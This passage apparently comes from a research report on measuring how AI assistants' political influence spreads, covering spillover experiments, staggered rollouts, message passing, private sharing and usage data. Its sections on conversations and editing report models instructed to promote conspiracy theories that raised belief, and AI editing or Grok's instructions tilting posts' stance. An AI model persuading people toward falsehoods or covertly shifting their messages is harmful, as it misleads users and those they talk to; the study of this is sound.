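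### Studies that followed a message to friends and family

Researchers can directly measure how influence spreads when they know who is connected to whom. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond and colleagues ran an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. Some saw an informational message about voting, and others saw a social version with pictures of friends who had reported voting. According to *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a review of such studies, only the social message raised turnout. It also affected close friends of the people who saw it (those they interacted with often on Facebook and probably knew in person), but not distant friends.

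In the 2010 Facebook experiment, people who saw the voting banner could also see voting messages in their feeds, so the researchers couldn't separate the banner's encouragement from the influence of friends. A later experiment tested the banner and the feed separately, and only the banner's effect spread to close friends. Spread therefore depends on how people receive a message as well as on what it contains, so it is risky to apply a spillover estimate from Facebook to an assistant.

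Researchers also know the ties within households. Before a 2012 election for police commissioner, Foos and de Rooij telephoned people in two-voter households in Birmingham, England, to see whether talk at home would affect turnout. Only about 45% of those they tried to reach got the message, according to *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020), which reanalyses the experiment. The paper also warns that a standard estimate can be close to zero when the direct effect and the spillover have the same sign.

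It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose a call raises turnout by 4 percentage points among the people who take it and by 3 points among the people they live with. Comparing the two people in each home gives an effect of 1 point. To find the spillover, researchers should compare the housemates with people in homes they never tried to call. If only 45% of the calls succeed, that comparison gives 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 points, and dividing by 0.45 recovers the 3. (This assumes that an unanswered call affects nobody.)

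The same design would work for an assistant. Researchers could recruit couples, have one partner discuss the driving charge with an AI, and survey the other a week later. That would measure how much of the AI's influence reaches one close contact, which the assigned-conversation experiments don't measure, but it would miss any influence on Paul's colleagues.

Without random assignment, similar opinions among friends are weak evidence that the opinions spread between them. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that if researchers observe two people only once, they can't tell whether the first influenced the second, the second influenced the first, or something else influenced both. For example, two friends might agree because they read the same newspaper.

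Studies on social media can use the platform's own record of who is connected to whom. *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), for instance, describes an experiment that randomized people's exposure to vaccination messages within Twitter's network in Indonesia and then looked for changes in belief offline. No such record exists for face-to-face conversations, and knowing what people tend to pass on would not show who they talk to. Researchers can try three methods of estimating the total effect without this record.

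### Randomizing whole regions

If people mostly talk to others in the same town, researchers can randomize towns instead of people. They give the assistant to everyone in some towns and to nobody in the others. In the example, opinion moves by 5 points in the towns with the assistant and doesn't move in the others, so the total effect is 5 points. Researchers don't need to know who talks to whom within a town.

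Official vote counts can serve as the outcome even though ballots are secret, because the count for a town includes Paul's vote. The review of spillover experiments describes a series of similar studies that placed lawn signs in randomly selected precincts to see how they affected the results.

Randomizing towns instead of people reduces the number of units from millions to perhaps a few hundred. A factory closure or a popular mayor can move a whole town's opinion, and surveying more of its residents doesn't average that out. If such local events give the changes in towns' average opinions an SD of 1 point over the campaign, then by the sample-size formula used for advertising, detecting a total effect of 1 point takes about 16 towns per group. Detecting half a point takes 63 per group.

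People also talk to people in other towns. If 20% of everyone's contacts live in other towns, half of which have the assistant, then opinion moves by 2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7 points in the treated towns and by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the untreated towns. The estimate, which is the difference between them, falls from 5 to 4.4. If 60% of contacts live elsewhere, which is plausible for people who argue mostly online, it falls to 3.2. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) notes that this error grows with the number of ties between groups, and that many networks are too well connected to divide into groups with few ties between them.

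Choosing groups so that fewer friendships cross between them reduces leakage but can increase chance variation. Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) explain in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* that groups containing most of their members' friendships also tend to contain similar people, so the groups differ more from one another. This tradeoff could be severe in politics, because the communities whose members talk mostly to one another may well be the ones whose members vote alike.

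Regions can also differ in access by accident, but then nobody has randomized which ones get the assistant, and selection bias returns.

### Extrapolating from a staggered rollout

Cortez and colleagues give the treatment to a growing random share of the population and track the average outcome across everyone, treated and untreated. Their method doesn't need borders between groups. Companies often release products this way already. LinkedIn, for example, might release a feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days.

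Let F(x) be the expected average opinion when a random share x of people have the assistant. The total effect is F(1) − F(0), but the researchers never observe F(1), because they stop well before everyone has the assistant. They have to extrapolate, which requires knowing what kind of curve F is.

Cortez and colleagues show that F is a polynomial whose degree, β, is the largest number of people whose treatments can combine to produce an effect on someone. With β = 1, the influences of a person's contacts add up, as in Yu and colleagues' model, and F is a straight line. With β = 2, two contacts can also have a joint effect. For example, Paul might believe the point about buses only after hearing it from both Ruth and a colleague. Because β + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree β, the researchers need one measurement before the rollout and β more during it.

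If Ȳₜ is the average opinion at stage t and xₜ is the share of people who have the assistant at that stage, the estimate is

total effect = Σₜ [ℓₜ(1) − ℓₜ(0)] × Ȳₜ,

with

ℓₜ(x) = Πₛ≠ₜ (x − xₛ) / (xₜ − xₛ).

The ℓ terms are the weights used to construct the only polynomial of that degree that passes through all the measured points. The total effect is the polynomial's value at 1 minus its value at 0.

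In the example with a spillover of 3, suppose the average opinion is 50 before the rollout. Once 20% of residents have the assistant, its direct effect adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points to the average and the spillovers add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the average is 51. With shares of 0 and 0.2, the weights are −5 and 5, and the estimate is

5 × 51 − 5 × 50 = 5.

That is correct, although four fifths of the city never had the assistant and the researchers knew nothing about anyone's contacts. Comparing users with non-users on the same day would still have given 2.

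### What the extrapolation costs

The weights multiply errors as well as effects. If each of the two averages has an independent error of about 0.1 points, the error in the total is

√(5² + 5²) × 0.1 ≈ 0.7 points.

To measure an average to within 0.1 points when opinions have an SD of 25, researchers have to survey about 62,500 people each time. Treating more people makes the estimate less sensitive to survey error. If the rollout reaches 50%, the weights are −2 and 2, and the same survey errors add only 0.3 points of error to the estimate.

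The total effect is much harder to estimate precisely when F is curved. Suppose the average rises by 3x + 2x², so the total effect is still 5 but part of it requires pairs of users. Researchers measure 50, 50.32 and 50.68 at shares of 0, 10% and 20%. The weights are now 35, −80 and 45, which give exactly 5. But errors of 0.1 in the three averages become an error of 9.8 points in the total, which makes the estimate useless. If the researchers instead fit a straight line to the first and last measurements, the survey error is small again, but the estimate is 3.4 rather than 5.

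Cortez and colleagues advise erring towards a low polynomial degree when the right one is unknown. Nobody knows the right degree for modelling influence on opinion, so an analyst would have to choose between a low degree, which gives a precise estimate that may be wrong, and a higher one, which gives an estimate too imprecise to be of much use.

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce the error by concentrating the rollout. Researchers could roll out the assistant to half of the residents in a random 40% of towns, instead of to 20% of people everywhere, and scale up the result. In the curved example, this cuts the error from 9.8 to about 2.5 points, but the estimate misses some of the effects that arise only when people in different towns both have the assistant. With a straight line, where the problem is already mild, concentrating the rollout doesn't reduce the weights.

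Events during the rollout can also bias the estimate. If favourable news about the charge raises everyone's opinion by 0.3 points between the measurements at 0 and 20%, extrapolating to 100% multiplies that rise by 5 and adds 1.5 points to the estimated effect. Larger surveys don't remove this bias, because the 0.3-point rise is a real change in opinion rather than sampling error.

Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating such changes from people who stay at their baseline throughout, then subtracting the estimate. This works if the researchers can find people whom the treatment has not reached even second-hand. They can't use everyone without the assistant. In the example, non-users move by 0.3 points because of the news and by 0.6 because of spillovers, while the whole population moves by 1.3. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.4, and multiplying by 5 gives 2, the same wrong answer as the ordinary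 experiment. A better comparison would be a similar city where the rollout has not started, if the same news reaches it and few of its residents know anyone in the first city.

### Learning from how outcomes change over time

Staggered rollout assumes that each measurement captures the full effect of treating the current share of people, but opinions may still be changing when the survey takes place. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) uses measurements taken while outcomes are still changing. The method estimates how a population's outcomes in one period depend on its outcomes in the previous period and on who is treated. It then applies this rule from the starting point onwards, once with everyone treated and once with no one treated.

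The contagion version of the example shows how this works. Researchers give the assistant to 20% of the city. In the first week the average opinion rises by 0.4 points. In the second week it stands 0.64 points above the starting level, because everyone has also moved by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The researchers assume a rule of the form

rise this week = b × rise last week + c × share with the assistant.

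The first week gives c = 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the second gives b = (0.64 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.6. With the share set to 1, the rule produces rises of 2, 3.2 and 3.92 points, eventually reaching 5. With the share set to 0, it produces no rise. The researchers have therefore found the total effect, 5 points, after two weeks, long before the city settles. If they had used a staggered rollout and stopped in the second week, they would have reported 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 points.

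In the full model, each person's next outcome is a weighted sum of "messages" from everyone in the population, plus noise. A message depends on the sender's current outcome, treatment and personal traits. Each weight measures how strongly one person influences another, and nobody observes these weights. Shirani and Bayati treat them as random draws and show that, in a large population, the distribution of outcomes then changes from one period to the next by a fairly simple rule. Randomizing the treatment helps because it activates a random sample of the hidden ties.

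A short experiment gives few periods for learning the rule. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (Shirani, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by drawing many subgroups from the same population. The treated share differs between subgroups, so each one adds information. The method holds out some subgroups and selects the version of the rule that predicts them best.

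### The test on two field experiments

Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, tested the method on two experiments in a service market, with about 7,000 and 4,000 units. The units were on the supply side, like drivers in a ride-sharing service, but the data provider did not allow a fuller description. The benchmark was the network-based method from the 2025 paper. It uses data on which customers each unit serves to calculate how much each unit is exposed to other treated units through shared customers, then predicts what would happen if every eligible unit were treated.

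The researchers published only the direction of each estimate and whether it was statistically significant at the 5% level, which an asterisk marks here.

| Experiment and metric | Ignoring spillovers | Network-based method | Causal message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first metric | Positive* | Negative | Negative* |
| A, second metric | Positive | Negative | Negative* |
| A, primary metric | Negative | Positive* | Positive* |
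| B, first metric | Positive | Positive | Positive* |
| B, second metric | Positive* | Positive | Positive |
| B, primary metric | Positive | Negative | Negative |

Causal message passing and the network-based method gave the same direction for all six estimates. This mattered for the decision in Experiment A, where an analyst who ignored spillovers would have missed an increase in the primary metric, which is bad. According to economic theory, ignoring spillovers would make the estimates for the first metric too high, and both methods lowered them.

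The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The methods agreed about significance in only three of the six cases. Without the sizes of the estimates, readers can't rule out that one method found an effect five times as large as the other did. The true effects are also unknown, and several researchers worked on both methods. The two papers also describe Experiment B differently. The 2025 paper gives about 8,000 units and a negative network-based estimate for the first metric, while the 2026 paper gives about 4,000 units and a positive estimate. If the estimate were negative, the two methods would disagree on that metric.

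Neither experiment concerned opinion, and the closest tests are simulations. Shirani and colleagues used real friendship networks from three Slovak towns on the social network Pokec (the largest network had 42,971 users) and simulated people who were more likely to adopt an opinion when more of their friends held it. Causal message passing came close to the true effect, while the usual comparisons often failed to show even its direction. However, the simulated people followed a formula that stayed the same throughout, which is the kind of stability the method needs.

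The method did less well on data from a simulated election. In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) used the simulator described in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), in which versions of GPT-4.1 played 20,000 users. The share of users who got a message encouraging them to vote rose from 0 to 20%, 40% and 80% over the last 40 days of the campaign. The method gave good estimates for a strong message that also showed what friends intended to do, but it overestimated the effect of a weak, purely informational message because it counted part of the general rise in voting intentions as an effect of the message.

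An assistant in everyday use seems more like the weak message, because the effect in the eight-week experiment was small. Opinion also often shifts before a vote for many other reasons.

### Whether opinion meets the assumptions

Tipping points are the clearest danger. People may keep an unpopular view to themselves until enough of those around them share it. Suppose nobody in the city passes on arguments for the charge until 40% of their contacts use the assistant, after which everyone moves by the full 3 points. A rollout that stops at 20% produces no spillovers, and the straight-line estimate is 2 instead of 5. The estimate is too high if influence saturates early. If people move by the full 3 points once one in five of their contacts uses the assistant, the average rises by 3.4 at a share of 20%, and the estimate is 17 instead of 5.

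Cortez and colleagues say that their low-degree assumption generally excludes both patterns. Shirani and Bayati say that their approach fails when influence starts only at a critical mass, because the rule estimated from the data no longer holds beyond that point. Randomizing towns works much better in these cases, because everyone in the treated towns has the assistant and the researchers can observe full deployment rather than extrapolate to it.

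Slow spread hurts a staggered rollout most. Paul voted three weeks after Ruth's conversation, so a schedule of five stages in five days would miss the effect on him. Waiting a month at each stage gives arguments time to spread, but it also leaves more time for news to change opinions and for the direct effects to fade. Causal message passing can in principle estimate spreading and fading together, provided both follow the same pattern throughout the campaign. They probably don't, because people talk about a referendum much more in the week before it than two months earlier.

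The network may also change, possibly because of the assistant itself. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people saw others more often when they gave up AI, so a person with an assistant may have fewer conversations in which to pass on its arguments. Staggered rollout assumes that ties stay fixed, and the benchmark in the 2026 test assumes that the treatment doesn't alter them. *Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Interference Effects under Unknown Network* (2025) estimates how effects spread within and between hidden communities, but it too treats the network as static and leaves changing networks to future research. In an experiment on whole towns, the total effect includes changes in who talks to whom, as long as those changes stay within the town.

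A few people also influence far more others than Ruth does. For example, a newspaper editor's use of an assistant might move half a million readers by 1 point in a city of a million people, adding 0.5 points to the total effect. In a rollout to 20% of the city, the editor has a one-in-five chance of being included, and adds 2.5 points to the estimate if included and nothing otherwise. The estimate would be right on average over many rollouts, but researchers run only one. Shirani and Bayati propose tracking each influencer's treatment separately, which requires knowing who the influencers are.

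Bhadra and Schweinberger describe a method that doesn't use the network, but it gives only a cautious lower limit on a treatment's effect, not an estimate of the total effect. The method assumes that the treatment pushes nobody in the opposite direction, which isn't true of Ruth's uncle.

Causal message passing also needs an outcome for every unit in every period. A ride-sharing company records every trip automatically, but people get tired of answering the same survey question each week, and answering it may make them think more about the charge. Even in the simulated election, users weren't online every day, so Shirani and Bayati had to merge the 40 days into four rounds.

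Small survey errors can also make the rule that the method learns very inaccurate. In the two-week calculation, the second week's rise was 0.64 points. If a survey measured it as 0.74, b would be 0.85 instead of 0.6, and the estimated total effect would be 13.3 instead of 5. If the survey measured it as 0.54, the estimated total would be 3.1. More weeks and larger treated shares would make the estimate steadier, but as with the staggered rollout, keeping the error to a tenth of a point requires about 62,500 people in each survey.

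## What can be learned about private sharing

Staggered rollouts and causal message passing estimate how far influence spreads without tracking individual messages. Tracking them would show what people pass on and in what form. Publishers and advertisers were trying to track shared links long before people asked AI assistants about politics.

### How a link loses its origin

When someone clicks on a link in a web page, the browser usually sends the new site the address of the page the visitor came from, known as the referrer. A newspaper's analytics software counts these addresses to work out how many readers came from Google or Facebook. Suppose Ruth pastes a newspaper article about the driving charge into the family WhatsApp chat and Paul taps on it. WhatsApp isn't a web page, so his browser has no address to send. The newspaper has no record of where he came from, and its software may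 file him under "typed/bookmarked", as if he had typed in the address himself.

The journalist Alexis Madrigal named this hidden traffic in *Dark Social* (2012). Quartz's *We have the history of the social web wrong*, a republished version of the article, explains how the analytics company Chartbeat estimated its size. Chartbeat counted the visitors without a referrer, excluding those who arrived at a homepage or section page. It assumed that the rest had followed a link, because nobody types out the long address of an individual article. On that assumption, 69% of the social traffic to a large set of media sites was dark, compared with 20% from Facebook and 6% from Twitter.

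Two years later Madrigal found that some of this traffic wasn't private. Facebook's mobile app often sent no referrer either, so its users looked just like Paul. Splinter's *Dark social traffic in the mobile app era* describes his test. He created a page that nobody would come across by chance, linked to it only from Facebook, and asked friends to open the link in the mobile app. Most of the visits showed up as "typed/bookmarked". Chartbeat then began to recognise the app by another part of the browser's request, and The Atlantic's dark social traffic fell by 40%.

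### The claim that over 80% of sharing is private

The often-repeated figure that 84% of online sharing is private comes from RadiumOne's *The Dark Side of Mobile Sharing* (2016). RadiumOne sold software for sharing web pages, and it also sold advertising aimed at people who shared privately, so it had a commercial interest in a high figure. Its data covered only February 2016 and only sharing that began on the websites of publishers and marketers that used its software.

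The 84% figure excludes sharing that doesn't start on a publisher's website. If someone sees an article in Facebook's feed and reshares it there, the publisher's website can't record it. Suppose people share 100 articles from these websites, 84 of them privately, and reshare another 200 within Facebook. Private sharing would then be 84 out of 300, or 28%. The true percentage could also be above 84%, because most of what people send to friends, such as photos and gossip, doesn't start on a publisher's website.

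RadiumOne also treated copying and pasting as private sharing. MarTech's *"Dark Social" Is Still Nearly 70 Percent Of Sharing Activity* explains that the company added a code to copied links so that it could recognise later clicks on them. But copying doesn't show where a link goes, and a visitor might paste it into a message, a public forum or a file of notes.

In RadiumOne's *The Light and Dark of Social Sharing*, which used data from August 2014, private channels accounted for 69% of shares but only 16% of clicks on shared content. The company attributed this to audience size, since a private message goes to one person or a few, while a Facebook post goes to many. Some copied links may also never have reached anyone.

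As the numbers spread, reports left out the limits of the data. Digiday's *Analytics nightmare* reported RadiumOne's 82% figure for phones as a percentage of all content shared on mobile. The evidence supports the weaker claim that in 2014 and 2016, people who shared pages from certain websites did so mostly by means that ordinary analytics couldn't detect.

Even a perfect count of links would miss Ruth's two sentences about buses, because they contained no link. If Paul repeats the point at work, he will use his own words. To follow an argument like that, researchers need either the messages themselves or an experiment that doesn't require them.

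### Donated message histories

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, but any member of a chat can export it. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a tool that makes this easy. A researcher visits a potential donor, who scans a code with their phone, sees a list of their group chats, and can remove any of them. The tool then collects messages sent in the remaining groups up to two months before the visit and two months after it.

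Few people agree to donate their WhatsApp chats. When Garimella and Chauchard approached randomly chosen people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India, fewer than 15% donated anything, even for a fairly large payment. More than half of those approached had no smartphone, no mobile data at the time or little use for WhatsApp. Local recruiters then filled quotas for different kinds of people, bringing in 379 donors with 1,094 groups in India and 201 donors with 792 groups in São Paulo, Brazil. Quotas ensure a mixture of ages and backgrounds, but people willing to share their chats may still differ from their neighbours in what they say in them.

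To protect privacy, the tool also leaves out one-to-one chats and groups with fewer than four members, so Ruth's four-member family chat would only just qualify. Leaving these chats out is a serious gap for studying influence. Donors had an average of 140 one-to-one chats in India and 171 in Brazil, while the median donated group had 104 members in India and 71 in Brazil. Chris Daniels, then a WhatsApp vice president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90% of messages in Brazil were one-to-one and that most groups had about six people.

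A donor can't consent on behalf of everyone else in a group. Garimella and Chauchard therefore use software to replace names and phone numbers with codes before storing the messages, and to blur faces in pictures. Field staff never see the content, but staff on the core team then check it for anything the software missed, such as a street sign in a photo.

Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used a much larger collection from Uttar Pradesh. In 2023 and 2024, 3,500 people donated more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups. The researchers traced items from group to group with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, image or video, and it stays nearly the same if someone crops or slightly edits the item.

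A hash shows that the same video appeared in one group at nine o'clock and in another at ten, but not whether the first group was the source, because both might have got the video from a group whose messages nobody donated. Liu and colleagues estimated the likely paths from the timing, then used a statistical model to fill in the missing groups. They found that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread to more groups and through more steps than other messages did. But they could classify only about 2,000 items, all of which WhatsApp had already marked as "forwarded many times".

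About three quarters of the messages in this collection were not forwards. These include arguments that people put in their own words, which hashing can't track. A donated chat also doesn't show whether an assistant helped write a message.

Researchers could address the second problem by asking people to donate their AI conversations as well. Software could then look for sentences that appear first in an assistant's answer and later in a message. It would find Ruth's two sentences because she pasted them unchanged. The software could run on her phone and send researchers only a count and a topic. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) supports this approach, reporting that a prototype app that gave users more control and sent less data off the phone still produced similar insights into their chats.

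People also donate single messages when they send them to a fact-checking tipline. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election with those in large public groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well, and often received it before the public groups did. In Brazil, 24 newsrooms ran a similar tipline during the 2018 election, according to First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*. Tiplines expose less of people's private lives than donated chats, since the sender picks each message. But people send in what they find suspicious, so a tipline is unlikely to receive a friendly remark about buses.

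### Giving up an app or its media

An experiment can measure how a private channel affects people without anyone reading their messages. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had some WhatsApp users in Brazil avoid images and videos on the app in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. These users came across fewer false rumours, but the researchers found no significant change in how accurate their beliefs were or how polarised they were.

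The result applies to pictures and videos, and to people who were willing to change how they used WhatsApp. Ruth's message was text, so it would have reached Paul anyway. Even if he had left WhatsApp, the experiment would have measured the effect of everything his contacts sent him, whether or not an assistant was involved.

Researchers could isolate the assistant's part by recruiting pairs of relatives and randomizing two things. A random half of the first relatives would discuss the driving charge with an AI, and a random half of the second relatives would be asked to leave WhatsApp for a week. Suppose the AI discussion moves the second relative by 3 points if that person is on WhatsApp and by 1 point if not. Being on WhatsApp then accounts for 2 points of the influence. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting this takes about 4,900 pairs in each of the four groups, because the estimate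 is a difference between two differences. The study would intrude little on privacy, since researchers can check that people stayed off WhatsApp from the phone's record of time spent in the app, without seeing any messages.

### Links and wordings as tracers

Madrigal knew where every visitor to his hidden page came from because he had put the link in only one place. An AI provider could do something similar on a larger scale by giving two random groups of users different links to the same page about the driving charge. Each visit would show which group the link came from, even after several people had passed it on. Everyone in a group should get the same link, because personal links would let the provider work out who had started each chain and perhaps who their friends were.

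When people repeat an assistant's claim without sharing a link, researchers can trace it by its wording. Suppose the charge would pay for a bus every five minutes. In some randomly chosen towns the assistant says "a bus every five minutes", and in the others it says "twelve buses an hour", which is also true. Researchers then search donated chats for the first phrase and find it in 60 of every 10,000 messages about the charge in the first set of towns and in 20 of every 10,000 in the second. The second set shows that people would have used the phrase in about 20 messages anyway, so the assistant's wording accounts for the other 40.

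That is a lower limit on how often people passed on the assistant's point, because anyone who says "loads more buses" has passed on the point without using the tracer phrase. Counting the phrase also doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone. The two wordings have to be equally accurate and helpful, or some users get worse answers for the sake of the measurement.

### Asking people what they passed on

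Surveys can ask people about conversations that leave no record. For RadiumOne's 2014 report, a market research company surveyed roughly 10,800 people, and 9,027 said they shared content online. Of those, 93% used private channels at least some of the time, and 32% used only private channels. Sharing only privately was more common among sharers aged 55 and over (46%) than among those aged 16 to 34 (19%), so a researcher who studies only public posts will miss older people disproportionately.

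Researchers studying AI influence do better to ask the sender than the recipient. Ruth may remember that she got the point about buses from an assistant, whereas Paul never knew. She is more likely to remember if researchers ask her that evening than a month later. They can also ask whether she passed on anything an assistant had told her, to how many people, and whether she used her own words. They don't need to ask for names or the message itself. She will still leave out anything she has forgotten or now thinks of as her own idea. Her answers can help researchers estimate how many people an argument reached, but not how many it persuaded.

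### What people would post after talking to an AI

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested with 1,272 Americans whether the conversations that change people's minds most also change what they pass on most. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and wrote a mock social media post about it. They then talked to an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and wrote another post. Both times they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share the post. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers didn't want to put more conspiracy theories online.

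Costello and colleagues counted a post as shared if its author gave a rating above 50. After conversations against the theory, the proportion of participants who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations in favour of the theory had little effect on average, but the effect differed greatly between models.

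| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, 0–100 scale | Change in people who would share a supporting post, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which cancels out the increases from the other three models. When Costello and colleagues compared only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it. None of the three increases in the table was statistically significant, though two came close. The asymmetry seems real, but "little effect" overstates it for an AI that follows its instructions.

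Part of the asymmetry could also reflect a change that would have occurred without a persuasive conversation, since there was no control group to measure it. If people are less keen to share a conspiracy post the second time they write one, whatever happens in between, then the measured fall of 23.9 points is larger than the true effect and the measured increases are smaller. If writing a second post alone lowered willingness to share by 5 points, for example, the true effects would be a fall of 18.9 points and, for Claude, a rise of 13.8.

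In the experiment, Claude changed beliefs more when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, but its arguments in favour had only a small effect on posts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing things that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. That concern may be weaker in a family chat than in public, and it may not apply to an ordinary argument about bus fares. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how often Ruth would pass on what an assistant told her, but the results give evaluators a good reason not to calculate it from her seven points.

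### How AI editing changes a message

Ruth also had the assistant write her message, which gave it a second chance to influence her relatives. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how this step can change the stance of a text. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics and asked them to draft a post or improve one, while keeping the author's voice and meaning. They then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and subtracted the original's score from the AI version's score.

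The models shifted the average stance of the posts they edited. Making every post more forceful would not explain this shift, because posts in favour would move up, posts against would move down, and the average would barely change. When improving posts, Gemma 3, a small Google model, moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The topics for this task included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the tilt may be a tendency to sound positive rather than a political leaning.

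A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of the tilt. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions. An evaluator should therefore test editing directly. This requires only a set of human-written texts and a model to edit them, so nobody needs access to private messages.

The scoring software learned from human posts, so it might score a polished text as closer to one side because of its style. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores moved in the expected direction when they gave the models a political viewpoint. This shows that opinion affects the scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect of style. The study also had no human readers. To find out whether the tilt affects readers' opinions, researchers could show Paul and people like him either the original message or the edited one, chosen at random, and ask what they think of the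 charge.

AI can also mediate between people when they read each other's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, by about 24 percentage points. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one line of X's instructions to Grok, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". They could run this test because X had published the instructions.

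### The simulated spread of a tilt

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what a tilt might do to a whole network. In each round, a person's new opinion is

λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' messages,

where λ is how stubborn the person is. The AI edits every message, so that an opinion x comes out as

m × x + (1 − m) × ν.

Here ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between contacts is balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the initial tilt in the messages multiplied by

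(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose opinion on the driving charge starts at an average of 45, the AI pulls towards 80, and m is 0.9. The AI then tilts the average message by 0.1 × (80 − 45) = 3.5 points. With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9 and average opinion eventually rises by 6.6 points, enough to give the charge a majority if opinions are spread evenly around the average. The rise is 16.6 points with λ = 0.1, but only 2.2 points with λ = 0.6, which is less than the tilt in the messages.

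The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the tilts they had measured for Gemma 3. When 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial tilt, the largest result across a range of assumptions about how stubborn people are and what they believed at the start. The users' opinions and the way they changed were simulated.

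Several of the model's assumptions make the spread look larger than it would probably be in practice. The simulated users who adopt the AI accept every edit in every round, and their contacts take each post at face value. Ruth's relatives know her and may give less weight to a message that sounds unlike her. The model also keeps each user's contacts fixed, but *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that AI can change how people communicate and therefore who talks to whom. If gentler messages keep Ruth and her uncle talking about the charge, they will hear more of each other's arguments.

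## Usage records, surveys and population trends

AI companies count what their users ask about, pollsters ask people how they use chatbots, and linguists track changes in how people write and speak. These sources describe assistants in everyday use and cover far more people than any experiment. They can show how often an assistant gets a chance to influence someone, but most of them have no randomized comparison group, so they are much weaker evidence of whether the assistant actually influenced anyone.

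### How often politics comes up

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study by a provider. It classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, which numbered 1.5 million according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. The study can't show how much of this was political, because none of its 24 topics is politics. Ruth's question about the cost of the driving charge would probably count as information seeking, as would a question about a celebrity.

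Donated conversations allow a closer look at these broad categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same main title, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They grouped similar conversations with software that didn't need a preset list of topics, and found clusters about current affairs in Nigeria and about religion in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's classification includes these subjects in more general topics. The donors were people who do small paid tasks online, so the results don't describe whole countries.

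Direct estimates of how often people discuss politics with AI assistants vary widely. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics makes up about 0.5% of Claude conversations in the United States, ranking 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. Anthropic found that less than 1% of Claude conversations touched on elections during the 2024 election year, with a spike before the US vote. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations with various models.

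Differences in definition explain some of the gap. Zu counts anything that engages public power, including a request for help with a complaint to a government agency. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections, elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of the political conversations. The share of conversations with political content also varies with the source of the data. It was 3.3% in WildChat, whose users had agreed to the release of everything they typed, and 18.7% among conversations that people had chosen to share through a public link.

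The share of conversations that are political differs from the share of people who have them. Suppose the average user has 50 conversations a month and 0.5% of all conversations are political, or one for every four users. If those conversations are spread randomly across users, about 22% of users have at least one that month, but if a few enthusiasts have five each, only 5% of users do. Evaluators need the share of people, which providers could easily publish.

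Most political use of AI assistants is practical. In 64.7% of the political messages in Zu's data, users asked for information or an explanation, and in 9.4% they expressed an opinion or argued. Only 3% of political conversations with Claude end in advice or a recommendation. These figures are only partly reassuring, because Ruth also wanted just information.

### How software classifies private chats

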